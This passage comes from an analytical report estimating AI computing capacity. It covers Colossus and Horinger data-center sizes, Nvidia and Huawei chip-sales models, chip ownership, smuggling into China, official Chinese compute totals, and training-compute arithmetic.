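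Images also did not show a complete change of user at Colossus 1. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of the site's capacity, which it described as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Epoch compared images from February and 15 June and found no major changes apart from some new solar panels. Colossus 2 has several users. Epoch lists Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI, and Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* adds the start-up Reflection AI, which signed an agreement in June. All of this is public only because the companies announced it or disclosed it to investors.

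### When a company's announcement is wrong: Ajman

For Khazna's data center in Ajman, by contrast, the company's statements were the weak evidence, and the Federation's study used images to correct them. The study had no utility figures or chip counts for the site and compared Khazna's press releases only with images.

Satellite images support Khazna's first press release, which announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil. A sharper image from May 2024 shows construction yards there, five months before the public knew what they were for. The evidence did not support the April 2025 claim about finished steel structures, but the roof was well advanced by November.

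Colossus 1 went from the first visible work, a new road in April 2024, to about 100,000 working chips in little more than four months. xAI could move this fast because the factory was already standing and it brought in its own power. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so an analyst who relied on that norm would have been misled in Memphis. The Federation used the same norm to doubt Khazna's promise to finish within 15 months, and the later target of December 2026 works out to 26 months.

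Reusing an existing building also removes some of the best evidence. At Ajman, analysts could follow the construction of the foundations, steel and roof in turn. The Electrolux factory dated from the early 2010s, so analysts had no new foundations from which to estimate the rows of cabinets inside.

The images of Ajman do not confirm its size either. Khazna announced 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. The Federation's study checks the building's progress but does not measure its power.

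### How fast the largest site has grown

Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 have each held the record for the most powerful AI data center. Epoch AI finds six records since mid-2024:

| Date | Largest site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
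| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |

The ten-month doubling time comes from a line fitted to these six points, which gives growth of 2.3 times a year. To test the effect of errors in its dates and power estimates, Epoch AI varied them at random 10,000 times, and most of the results fell between 1.5 and 2.9 times a year. Epoch bases its seven-month doubling time for computing capacity on ten records, which give growth of 3.3 times a year, with an equivalent range of 2.3 to 5.1. If both central estimates are right, the largest sites get about 40 per cent more computing from each megawatt every year.

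New Carlisle has since retaken the lead. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log that Epoch's software generates from its database, records the site's increase to 1,037 MW on 19 October. Epoch had projected that exact date in September, so the entry may be the earlier forecast rather than a new observation. Another version of Epoch's database, which has no clear date, puts Colossus 2 back in first place at 1,246 MW.

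The trend may not last. Epoch expects three sites to set power records in 2028, each with about half the power that the trend predicts. It expects no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Its data mostly cover the United States, and it acknowledges that it may have missed a record-holding site elsewhere.

At a growth rate of 2.3 times a year, the power of the largest site increases by a factor of about 1.5 in six months. Epoch's opening dates can be off by six months, and its typical error in measuring a site's size is a factor of 1.4. For a programme growing this fast, an analyst therefore needs an accurate opening date about as much as an accurate size.

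## The world's AI chips: counting sales and tracing owners

Analysts estimate how much computing capacity sits in unknown data centers by subtracting the chips in known sites from the number sold worldwide. They can estimate worldwide sales because so few companies design and make AI chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how countries could enforce an international agreement on AI, and much of their answer depends on this narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, the parts that do the arithmetic, and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory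 that supplies an AI chip with data. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

Inspectors with access to these factories could count chips as they leave, but outside analysts have to start from the sellers' financial reports.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

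For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a calculation of this form:

Number of chips = revenue from AI computing products × share of that revenue from one type of chip ÷ average price of that chip

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter. Software and cloud rental account for a few per cent of it, and Epoch treats the remaining 95 to 99 per cent as hardware. The share of each chip type comes mostly from remarks Nvidia's managers make when presenting results. Prices come from press reports and analysts.

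In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products was $102.3 billion, or about $99 billion after removing 3 per cent for software and cloud services. About $13 billion of this came from the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. Another $11 billion came from the first chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes those at Abilene. That leaves about $75 billion for the H100 and H200, which Nvidia calls its Hopper generation. Epoch AI's price range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, so Nvidia sold between 2.3 and 3.0 million Hoppers. At the middle price of $28,200, the figure is 2.7 million, the same as Epoch's estimate for 2024.

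Most of the uncertainty comes from the price. Analysts' figures for an H100 in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000, which would give 1.9 to 3.8 million chips. Some of these figures cover the chip alone, and others include its share of a complete server, which by one estimate costs 38 per cent more than the chips inside it. Epoch's narrower range therefore depends on its judgement about which reports to trust.

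Epoch AI's model can now be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so his figure amounts to 3 million chips. The model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

The close match on Hoppers is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in January 2026 its analysts found a bug that had made their Hopper prices too high. Fixing it pushed the number of Hoppers above Nvidia's own figure, so they raised their price assumptions until the total was almost back where it started. The Blackwell estimate is a better test, and it is 15 per cent too low. Epoch suggests that it may have set the Blackwell price too high or missed sales of cheaper versions,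 but it has not settled on a cause. If the missing 460,000 chips were standard Blackwells, at roughly 2.5 H100e each, they would add more than a million H100e.

Estimates for the other designers are less certain. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom and does not publish how many. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's spending on them and divides it by a price per chip, which it calculates from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. In January 2026 Epoch concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed, so it raised its estimate of Google's computing capacity by 36 per cent, although its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5 per cent.

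The largest revision was to the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. Epoch first inferred total sales of about 2.5 million from the number of chips at Project Rainier, then lowered the figure to about 1.4 million using Amazon's own disclosures. An analyst who estimates a company's total stock from its most visible sites could make the same mistake.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 per cent intervals for individual chips and periods, most of which extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. It does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this probably makes little difference, since most of the capacity is less than two years old.

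Cumulative AI chip sales through the end of 2025 come to 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch data note. Epoch's earlier total of roughly 15 million probably left out much of the final quarter, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales through September 2025 at about 16 million. In the same article, Epoch expected the stock to grow about threefold in 2026, as it had in 2025, which would bring it to around 60 million H100e by the end of the year.

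### Who owns the chips

Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, but it does not publish how much each customer buys. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3 per cent to Meta in January 2025. The large buyers pay 5 to 10 per cent less per server, so Epoch raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 per cent.

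Capital spending, the money that companies put into buildings and equipment, is a rough check on these shares. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue had stayed at 11 per cent in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch found this implausible and raised its estimate to about 13 per cent. The check works poorly for Google, which spends heavily on its own chips, and for Amazon, which also builds warehouses.

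Some smaller owners disclose more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported 250,000 chips and 360 MW at the end of 2024. The chips it added that year average 1,472 watts each. Epoch's method for data centers, which it also applied at Abilene, predicts 1,454 watts, so CoreWeave's figures support the method if the 360 MW is IT power, as Epoch assumes. For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power. Epoch converted this into chips, added those awaiting installation, and estimated a total of about 520,000 chips, or 852,000 H100e. At typical rental prices, the installed chips would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

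Epoch bases its ownership estimate for xAI on its estimates of the two Colossus sites. It also infers the chip types at some data centers from its ownership estimates, so its ownership and data center figures are not fully independent.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to draw up the account for the end of 2025. They write that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips" to the company that owns them. The unit is actually H100e, as the owners' holdings show:

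| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 14.3 million |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million |
| All others | 3.36 million |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's finding that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Together with CoreWeave and xAI, they held 15.7 million H100e, the amount that Koopmanschap and Barten describe as traced. The number of physical chips is much smaller. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100e, for example, are 520,000 chips.

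A chip therefore counts as "traced" only if it belongs to one of seven companies, and many of the others have known or likely owners. Epoch AI thinks that dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of what remains. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e. Some of the chips belong to "sovereign AI" projects, which Nvidia says made up 15 per cent of its data center revenue in 2025, with most of the customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Governments promote these projects, but companies usually own the hardware. The untraced group also includes AMD's MI300A, a chip used mainly for scientific computing at places such as the American national laboratories.

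A chip's owner is also not always its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so Oracle's chips at Abilene count as Oracle's although OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI could estimate OpenAI's computing capacity, about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, because OpenAI had disclosed that it was renting 1.9 GW. A secret state programme would have no reason to publish such a figure. The "Chinese companies" row covers firms based in China and does not show which of them work for the Chinese government.

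### How many of the chips have an address

Epoch's list of data centers covers a much smaller share of the total. It covered 15 per cent of the computing capacity that chip companies had delivered as of November 2025, and this share rose to 26 per cent on 31 March 2026, 44 per cent in September and 46 per cent on 3 December. In November 2025, Epoch had not yet located the other 85 per cent, but some press reports reversed the two shares. The news site TechSpot, for instance, wrote that obscure, hidden facilities accounted for roughly 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

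The 90 per cent interval around the December figure, 30 to 79 per cent, is so wide partly because nobody knows exactly how long a chip takes to go from sale to use. For the March figure, *Largest AI Data Center* divides the 5.2 million H100e in operation at known sites by the 20.2 million sold by three months earlier. If the delay were six months, it should divide by the roughly 16 million sold by the end of September 2025, and coverage would be 33 per cent instead of 26. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of that year it was getting chips running within weeks. The delay is longer when Nvidia sells the chips to a server manufacturer, because Nvidia records the sale before the final customer receives them.

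Most of the chips that Epoch AI has not located have known owners. Even if the seven companies owned all 5.2 million H100e at Epoch's listed sites in March, they would also have owned at least 10.5 million of the 15 million H100e that Epoch had not located. Epoch's list mostly covers data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so it misses many older sites owned by companies like Google and Microsoft.

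Coverage is also uneven between countries. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation that uses Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September list are Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources. The worldwide figure of 46 per cent therefore implies much better coverage of the United States than of China.

### What a hidden programme could draw from the remainder

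Koopmanschap and Barten use the tally of chip owners to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They think that more research could trace much of the 4.5 million H100e outside the seven companies, leaving "on the order of a million". A secret cluster could then hold no more than that, because the rest would have known owners. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the reduction from 4.5 million to about one million, which is their judgement rather than a count.

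Abilene has about one million H100e of computing capacity and needs 824 MW of IT power for it. The same capacity in older H100 chips would need about 1.5 GW, at CoreWeave's 1,472 watts each. To build a site with this capacity in secret, a government would have to gather chips from many small buyers and hide a building the size of the largest in the world. The remainder is therefore a generous upper limit on the size of any single hidden cluster, though a programme could spread its chips over several smaller sites.

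The limit is much less reliable for a whole state programme. The possible error in the total is as large as the remainder, since the Blackwell shortfall alone could exceed a million H100e. The figures also stop at the end of 2025. If the total tripled in 2026 and the untraced share stayed the same, the limit would rise to about three million.

A government could also buy chips through intermediaries, but the purchase would still appear in Nvidia's revenue. Half a million Blackwells at around $37,000 each would cost $18.5 billion, about a sixth of what Nvidia earned from AI computing products in the nine months to October 2025. Analysts would count the chips among those of "all others", without seeing the buyer's name.

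### Smuggled chips

American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China without a licence, so some Chinese buyers obtain them illegally. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China this way in 2024 and 2025. Its central estimate for the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought legally since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, so the illegal trade may be bigger than the legal one.

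Epoch's high estimate is more than five times its low one because the evidence consists of scattered cases. An earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist, which Epoch cites, put the number of smuggled chips at over 100,000 in 2024 alone. After the United States banned the H20 in spring 2025, reports described more than a billion dollars' worth of black-market sales in one quarter. Prosecutors have since accused employees of the server company Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million and possibly $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to China. At about $35,000 per H100 in a complete server, that is 14,000 to 71,000 chips. Even the upper figure is only about a quarter of Epoch's low estimate, or a little under half if the servers held Blackwells. Analysts therefore have to infer most of the estimated trade from less direct evidence than the Supermicro case provides.

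Smuggled chips still appear in the worldwide total, because Nvidia sold them before they were smuggled. Epoch believes most went through server manufacturers or small Asian cloud companies, which would place them among "all others" in the table. If so, between 9 and 48 per cent of that row is really in China, and Chinese buyers hold between 1.4 and 2.7 million H100e instead of 1.12 million. These estimates don't show how many went to the state. They also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, a practice American rules still allowed in early 2026.

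### Domestic production and chips taken over from firms

A state that makes its own chips does not have to buy or smuggle them. Legal Nvidia purchases account for only about 400,000 of the 1.12 million H100e in the "Chinese companies" row, and most of the rest are Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI has no revenue figures for Ascend chips like those it has for Nvidia's, so it combines estimates from analysts and the press. It also assumes that Huawei sells everything it makes and assigns all of it to Chinese companies as a group, so the estimate would not change if Huawei delivered part of its output to a government laboratory.

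A secret factory is much less likely. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a plant able to make the most advanced AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly, and they expect this to remain true for some years. It would be easier for a state to hide where a known factory's chips go than to hide the factory itself.

The largest supply available to the United States government is the 14.3 million H100e owned by five American companies. Berg and Ho's national project would have to draw on these chips, because it needs 27 million H100e, several times the amount that has not been traced to an owner. If the government took over capacity at Google or Microsoft by contract, Epoch's ownership figures would not change. They still count Colossus 1 as xAI's, although Anthropic now uses all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes newer estimates of who uses the chips,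 but they cover five companies and no government.

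## Huawei's Horinger site: estimating capacity inside China

Huawei builds data centers for its own Ascend chips, and one of the largest is in Horinger, part of the city of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Analysts lacked most of the kinds of documents that helped them at Abilene and Memphis. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (version of 6 November 2026) relies on satellite images, the cooling model from Abilene, company disclosures and estimates of chip supply. It estimates that the campus has 170 MW of IT power, 81,000 H100e of computing capacity and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That is about 18 per cent of the power and 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

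### Building by building

Land clearing began in October 2023, after an official ceremony, in three zones called West, South and North. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, report that villages were demolished to make room. The three-storey buildings in each zone are nearly identical, but their roofs differ. One building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. Buildings full of AI servers need far more cooling, so Cottier and Bye left the North zone out of their estimate. They also had documents from Huawei indicating that the campus uses "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly for training and running large models.

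Epoch then had to work out which of the remaining buildings were running. Its best clue was the coloured ghosts that moving fan blades leave in satellite images, because the camera records different colours at slightly different moments. The table lists the evidence for each building, and the last two columns show the steps by which Epoch's cumulative total rises.

| Building | Epoch's opening date | Evidence | IT power | H100e |
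|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | 11 June 2025 | Finished exterior, turning fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | 12 May 2026 | Finished exterior, turning fans, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | 18 August 2026 | Finished exterior, turning fans | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | 22 December 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 (South) | 17 February 2028 (forecast) | Earlier construction times | 135 MW | 37,000 |

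On 5 March 2026, water vapour was condensing above some of Building 1's cooling towers, which suggested that the building was still running nine months after it opened. Building 4 had its cooling towers by then, but they had no vapour above them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch did not count it until May.

Each opening date is the date of the image that first shows the building running, so the building may have started earlier. Building 5 was almost complete on 12 May and running on 18 August, so its date could be up to about three months late. Such gaps matter in China because builders there routinely finish a 100 MW data center in under 12 months, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

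The only official record in Epoch's timeline, apart from the opening ceremony, concerns Building 2. A local government announced that the building had passed its "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September 2026, a step towards putting it into operation. Epoch inferred that the structure was finished, because there had been little construction activity in mid-August, and guessed that installing the servers would take three more months.

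Epoch's forecast for Building 6 involves more guesswork. Epoch estimated the opening date by averaging the construction times of previous buildings at Horinger (about two years) and a similar one at Huawei's Wuhu campus (550 days). The building can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch assumes from the timing that these will be the 950DT version. By Epoch's figures, it will have about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 in the buildings now running. Horinger would therefore add a lot of power without a proportional increase in computing capacity, unlike Google's Omaha site.

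### From cooling towers to 81,000 H100e

Cottier and Bye estimate from the cooling equipment that Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch's directory page lists 216 MW for the same four buildings because Epoch assumes that some of their rack space is empty. It multiplies capacity by the rack occupancy rate reported for the Horinger New Area, about 76 per cent, which gives 217 MW, close to the listed figure. Without Building 2, Epoch's total is 170 MW, an estimate of the IT power of the equipment installed in three buildings that could support about 224 MW.

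The 76 per cent figure covers the whole district. Global Times' *A glimpse of Horinger data center cluster in N China* (2023) puts the capacity of the local cluster at about 950,000 servers, and China Telecom is among the other companies there. The rate for Huawei's AI buildings could be quite different, and may well be higher, since Everlyn and colleagues find that China has both many empty data centers and a shortage of AI capacity. Even if the three buildings were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100e, less than a tenth of Colossus 2.

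Epoch also compared its 286 MW cooling estimate with two other measures, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The campus's substation came to 304 MW, 6 per cent above the estimate, and its backup generators to 230 MW, 20 per cent below it. The agreement is less close if 304 MW is the substation's full rating, because part of that power has to run the cooling. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the computers would get only 217 to 253 MW.

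To estimate the number of chips from the power, Epoch assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier, which gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. (The occupancy rate is also 0.76, by coincidence.) The next table separates the evidence in the images from everything else.

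| Step | Evidence from images | Other evidence and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which buildings are for AI | Dense cooling on the roofs | Huawei's documents about its servers |
| 286 MW in four buildings | Type, size and number of cooling units | Heat that a typical unit removes |
| Three buildings running | Fans, vapour, cars, finished exteriors | That a running building is filled to the usual level |
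| 170 MW installed | None | Occupancy of 76 per cent |
| 113,000 chips | Opening dates only | Huawei's sales, a four-month delay, power per chip |
| 81,000 H100e | None | Huawei's figures for chip speed |

Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The top is almost four times the bottom, a far wider spread than at Abilene. Even 141,000 H100e would be only 13 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, but Horinger's rank among Chinese sites is much less certain. After a broad search of the main Chinese hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, Wuhu and a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, that belongs to the data center landlord VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e at the Ulanqab campus, well inside the interval for Horinger, and identifies the owner and user of the chips only as "possibly" ByteDance,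 the company behind TikTok.

### Huawei's chip output as evidence

Huawei's total output limits how many Ascend chips any site can hold. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11 per cent of all the 910Cs. If the 123,000 H100e at Ulanqab also come from 910Cs, as Epoch believes, that campus has about 162,000 of the chips, and the two campuses together hold nearly 30 per cent of all the 910Cs sold. This is possible, but it limits how many other sites of the same size there could be.

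The sales figures are estimates. One way to check them is to count dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a chip. SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. A 910C uses two dies, so the chips in Epoch's estimate would need about 2.4 million. TSMC's dies alone would be enough, without counting any made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

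Analysts disagree about how many chips Huawei finished in a given year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 total at 805,000. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treats 800,000 as double the highest public estimates. Estimating the total is difficult partly because dies need high-bandwidth memory to become usable AI chips, and Epoch AI considers this memory Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch expects the Ascend chips made in 2026 to have less than 4 per cent of the computing capacity of the chips Nvidia ships that year.

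The credibility of announced projects also depends on chip output. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report that TechNode (2026) summarises. At the conversion rate Epoch uses for Horinger's Building 6, that is about 78,000 H100e, nearly as much as Horinger has now. The schedule depends on Huawei's production. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' requests and currently has no plans to train models on them.

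### Planned chips in the Xinjiang desert

In 2025 Bloomberg investigated data centers in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, mainly by reviewing investment approvals, tenders and corporate filings, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. The documents covered plans for 39 sites to use a total of more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, both covered by American export controls. The Decoder reports that the documents did not show where the chips would come from. The energy company Nyocor planned a first phase of 250 servers, with about 2,000 chips, to lease to the start-up Infinigence AI.

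About 70 per cent of the planned capacity, or about 80,500 chips by Tom's Hardware's calculation, was in a single state-owned complex near the city of Yiwu in Xinjiang. At CoreWeave's figure of 1,472 watts per chip, the complex would need roughly 120 MW of IT power. The cooling model could measure a load that large, but could not show whether the chips were smuggled H100s or Ascends.

People familiar with American investigations of chip smuggling doubted the plans, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by the link blog skybrian-links. None of them had known about the buildout in Xinjiang. They believed there were banned chips in China, but they knew of no network able to obtain more than 100,000 and send them to one place. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had gathered 115,000 banned Nvidia chips or could do so, or that smaller numbers had gone to centralised sites, though construction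 near Yiwu continued.

Epoch's later estimate that at least 300,000 H100e reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025 makes the total of 115,000 look less far-fetched, but it does not support the harder part of the claim, that most of them would end up in one complex. The documents are good evidence that local authorities approved the buildings and that companies hoped to fill them. An analyst who added 115,000 chips to a list of China's computing capacity would have been counting planned chips as installed ones.

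The investigation also shows that more Chinese records exist than the lack of online permits suggests. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that public tenders make the country's AI buildout "far from opaque". Its example is a China Telecom tender for an estimated 5,248 AI servers, or about 42,000 chips if each server holds eight, like those in Nyocor's plan. Outside analysts should read such tenders, but a tender is also only a plan, and companies that buy privately do not have to publish one.

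Everlyn and colleagues give several reasons why China's data center capacity is difficult to measure. ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of it, is not publicly traded and rents nearly all of its space. Several of the largest landlords are also unlisted, and most of the original documents are in Chinese. Published estimates of the total differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, from more than 1,000 buildings, is over 24 GW, including data centers that do no AI work. It excludes about twice as much planned capacity, made up of 20 GW with delivery dates and 30 GW of announced projects.

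Reporters can visit some of these places. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* describes farmers in Ulanqab who have sold land to developers, and about 30 roadside food stalls that feed the builders. The state news agency Xinhua reported that the city had signed 109 computing projects. A state that wanted to hide its programme would not publicise it like this, and the methods that worked at Horinger and Ulanqab remain untested on a Chinese site that the government was trying to conceal.

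### The totals that China publishes

China's government regularly publishes the country's total "intelligent computing" capacity, meaning the capacity of AI chips as opposed to general-purpose processors. The unit is EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the total that the industry ministry announced for the end of March 2026. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reports that the count uses 16-bit numbers (FP16), which is the most important detail for a comparison.

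An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. One EFLOPS at 16-bit precision therefore equals about 1,000 H100s, which makes the official figures easy to convert.

| Date | Official total | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | 0.8 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,400 EFLOPS | 2.4 million |

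The first figure comes from Tao (2025), *China's AI compute centers*, and the second from China Daily (2026), *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025*. The last comes from the National Institute of Data Development, as Internet Info Agency (2026) reports. The institute described it as a 50.9 per cent increase since the end of 2025, which implies 1,590 EFLOPS at that date. This is exactly the ministry's figure, so the two bodies seem to be using the same series.

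Older totals do not belong in this table because they probably use a different unit. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites an industry ministry figure of 90 EFLOPS of AI capacity for the end of 2024, out of 280 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds. China cannot have increased its AI capacity almost ninefold in the next six months. The government's plan, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, set a 2025 target of more than 300 EFLOPS, 35 per cent of it intelligent computing. Hanso (2025) notes in *More Than Meets the AI* that this target was in 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform far more slowly than lower-precision ones.

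The change has misled outside readers. Strider and SCSP (2025) identified more than 750 EFLOPS of projected capacity in Chinese data center projects and described it as well above the official target of 105 EFLOPS. If the projects used 16-bit figures, most of that gap comes from the units. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the official total with the Top500 supercomputer ranking, but also explains that the Top500 uses a more demanding standard that gives much lower figures.

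Chinese documents probably differ in which machines they classify as "intelligent". A Chinese white paper, also translated by CSET, put the intelligent share of national computing power at over 40 per cent in 2020, when the total was 135 EFLOPS. The official share was 32 per cent at the end of 2024, even though China had spent the intervening years building AI data centers.

In the same units, the official total is fairly close to outside counts. Epoch estimated that Chinese companies had 1.12 million H100e at the end of 2025, or between 1.4 and 2.7 million with smuggled chips. The official 1.6 million is inside that second range. Operators may be reporting smuggled chips along with the rest, or local officials may be exaggerating, but the total alone isn't enough to tell which. IDC, a market research firm, used the same units as the ministry but projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025,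 about a third below the figure the ministry later announced.

Some outside estimates are higher than the official total partly because they include foreign chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. The official total appears to cover only machines in China, since officials break it down by domestic hub. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted 4.6 million H100e available to China in 2026, including about 1 million in foreign clouds, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The remaining 3.6 million is still about 50% more than the official total for June, and a few months of growth would explain only part of that gap.

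ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares a count of China's chips, about 2.7 million H100e including access to Western clouds, with an estimate of how many it needs. The estimate starts from 237,000 H100e running continuously to serve users, allows for idle time and adds 128,000 for training, which makes about 558,000. Dividing by 20 per cent, the assumed share of all chips in China that are working at any moment, gives 2.8 million. The agreement is weak support for either number, because the estimate would be 5.6 million if the share were 10 per cent and 1.9 million if it were 30 per cent. The 558,000 also already includes idle chips, so dividing by 20 per cent counts some idle chips twice. Starting only from the roughly 340,000 that are working would give 1.7 million, close to the official total for the end of 2025.

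The government also publishes some figures on location. Eight national hubs held more than 80 per cent of the capacity in March 2026 and nearly 90 per cent in June. In March, a national platform for monitoring and allocating computing power had connected 1.37 million of the 1.88 million PFLOPS (thousandths of an EFLOPS), so officials can observe almost three-quarters of the total through one system. They could probably break the total down by site and perhaps by user, but the published figures give no detail below the level of the eight hubs.

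## Grok 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3: from hardware to a single training run

The estimates for Abilene, Memphis and Horinger give the number of chips at a site, but a developer can use the same chips for one huge model, for hundreds of small experiments or for answering customers. To get from hardware to a single model, analysts use this formula:

Training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

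Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. It is far below 100 per cent even in a well-run cluster, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Outsiders can estimate the first two terms from power and chip type, but satellite images and permits give almost no information about the last two.

Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s, which have a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. If they all work on one model for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, the training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other plausible assumptions give very different answers for the same building.

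| Days | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 90 | 15% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 90 | 35% | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 120 | 35% | 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 150 | 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The top of this range is almost nine times the bottom, whereas Epoch's typical error in measuring a site's power is a factor of 1.4.

Utilisation also depends on the stage of training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They assume only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training process rewards the good ones, because generating the attempts uses chips inefficiently. They mostly measure these percentages against a chip's 16-bit speed, which is half the 8-bit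 speed in the table. At 16-bit precision, 90 days at 35 per cent is 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An analyst who takes the percentage from one source and the peak speed from another can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Grok 4: scaling up from the previous model

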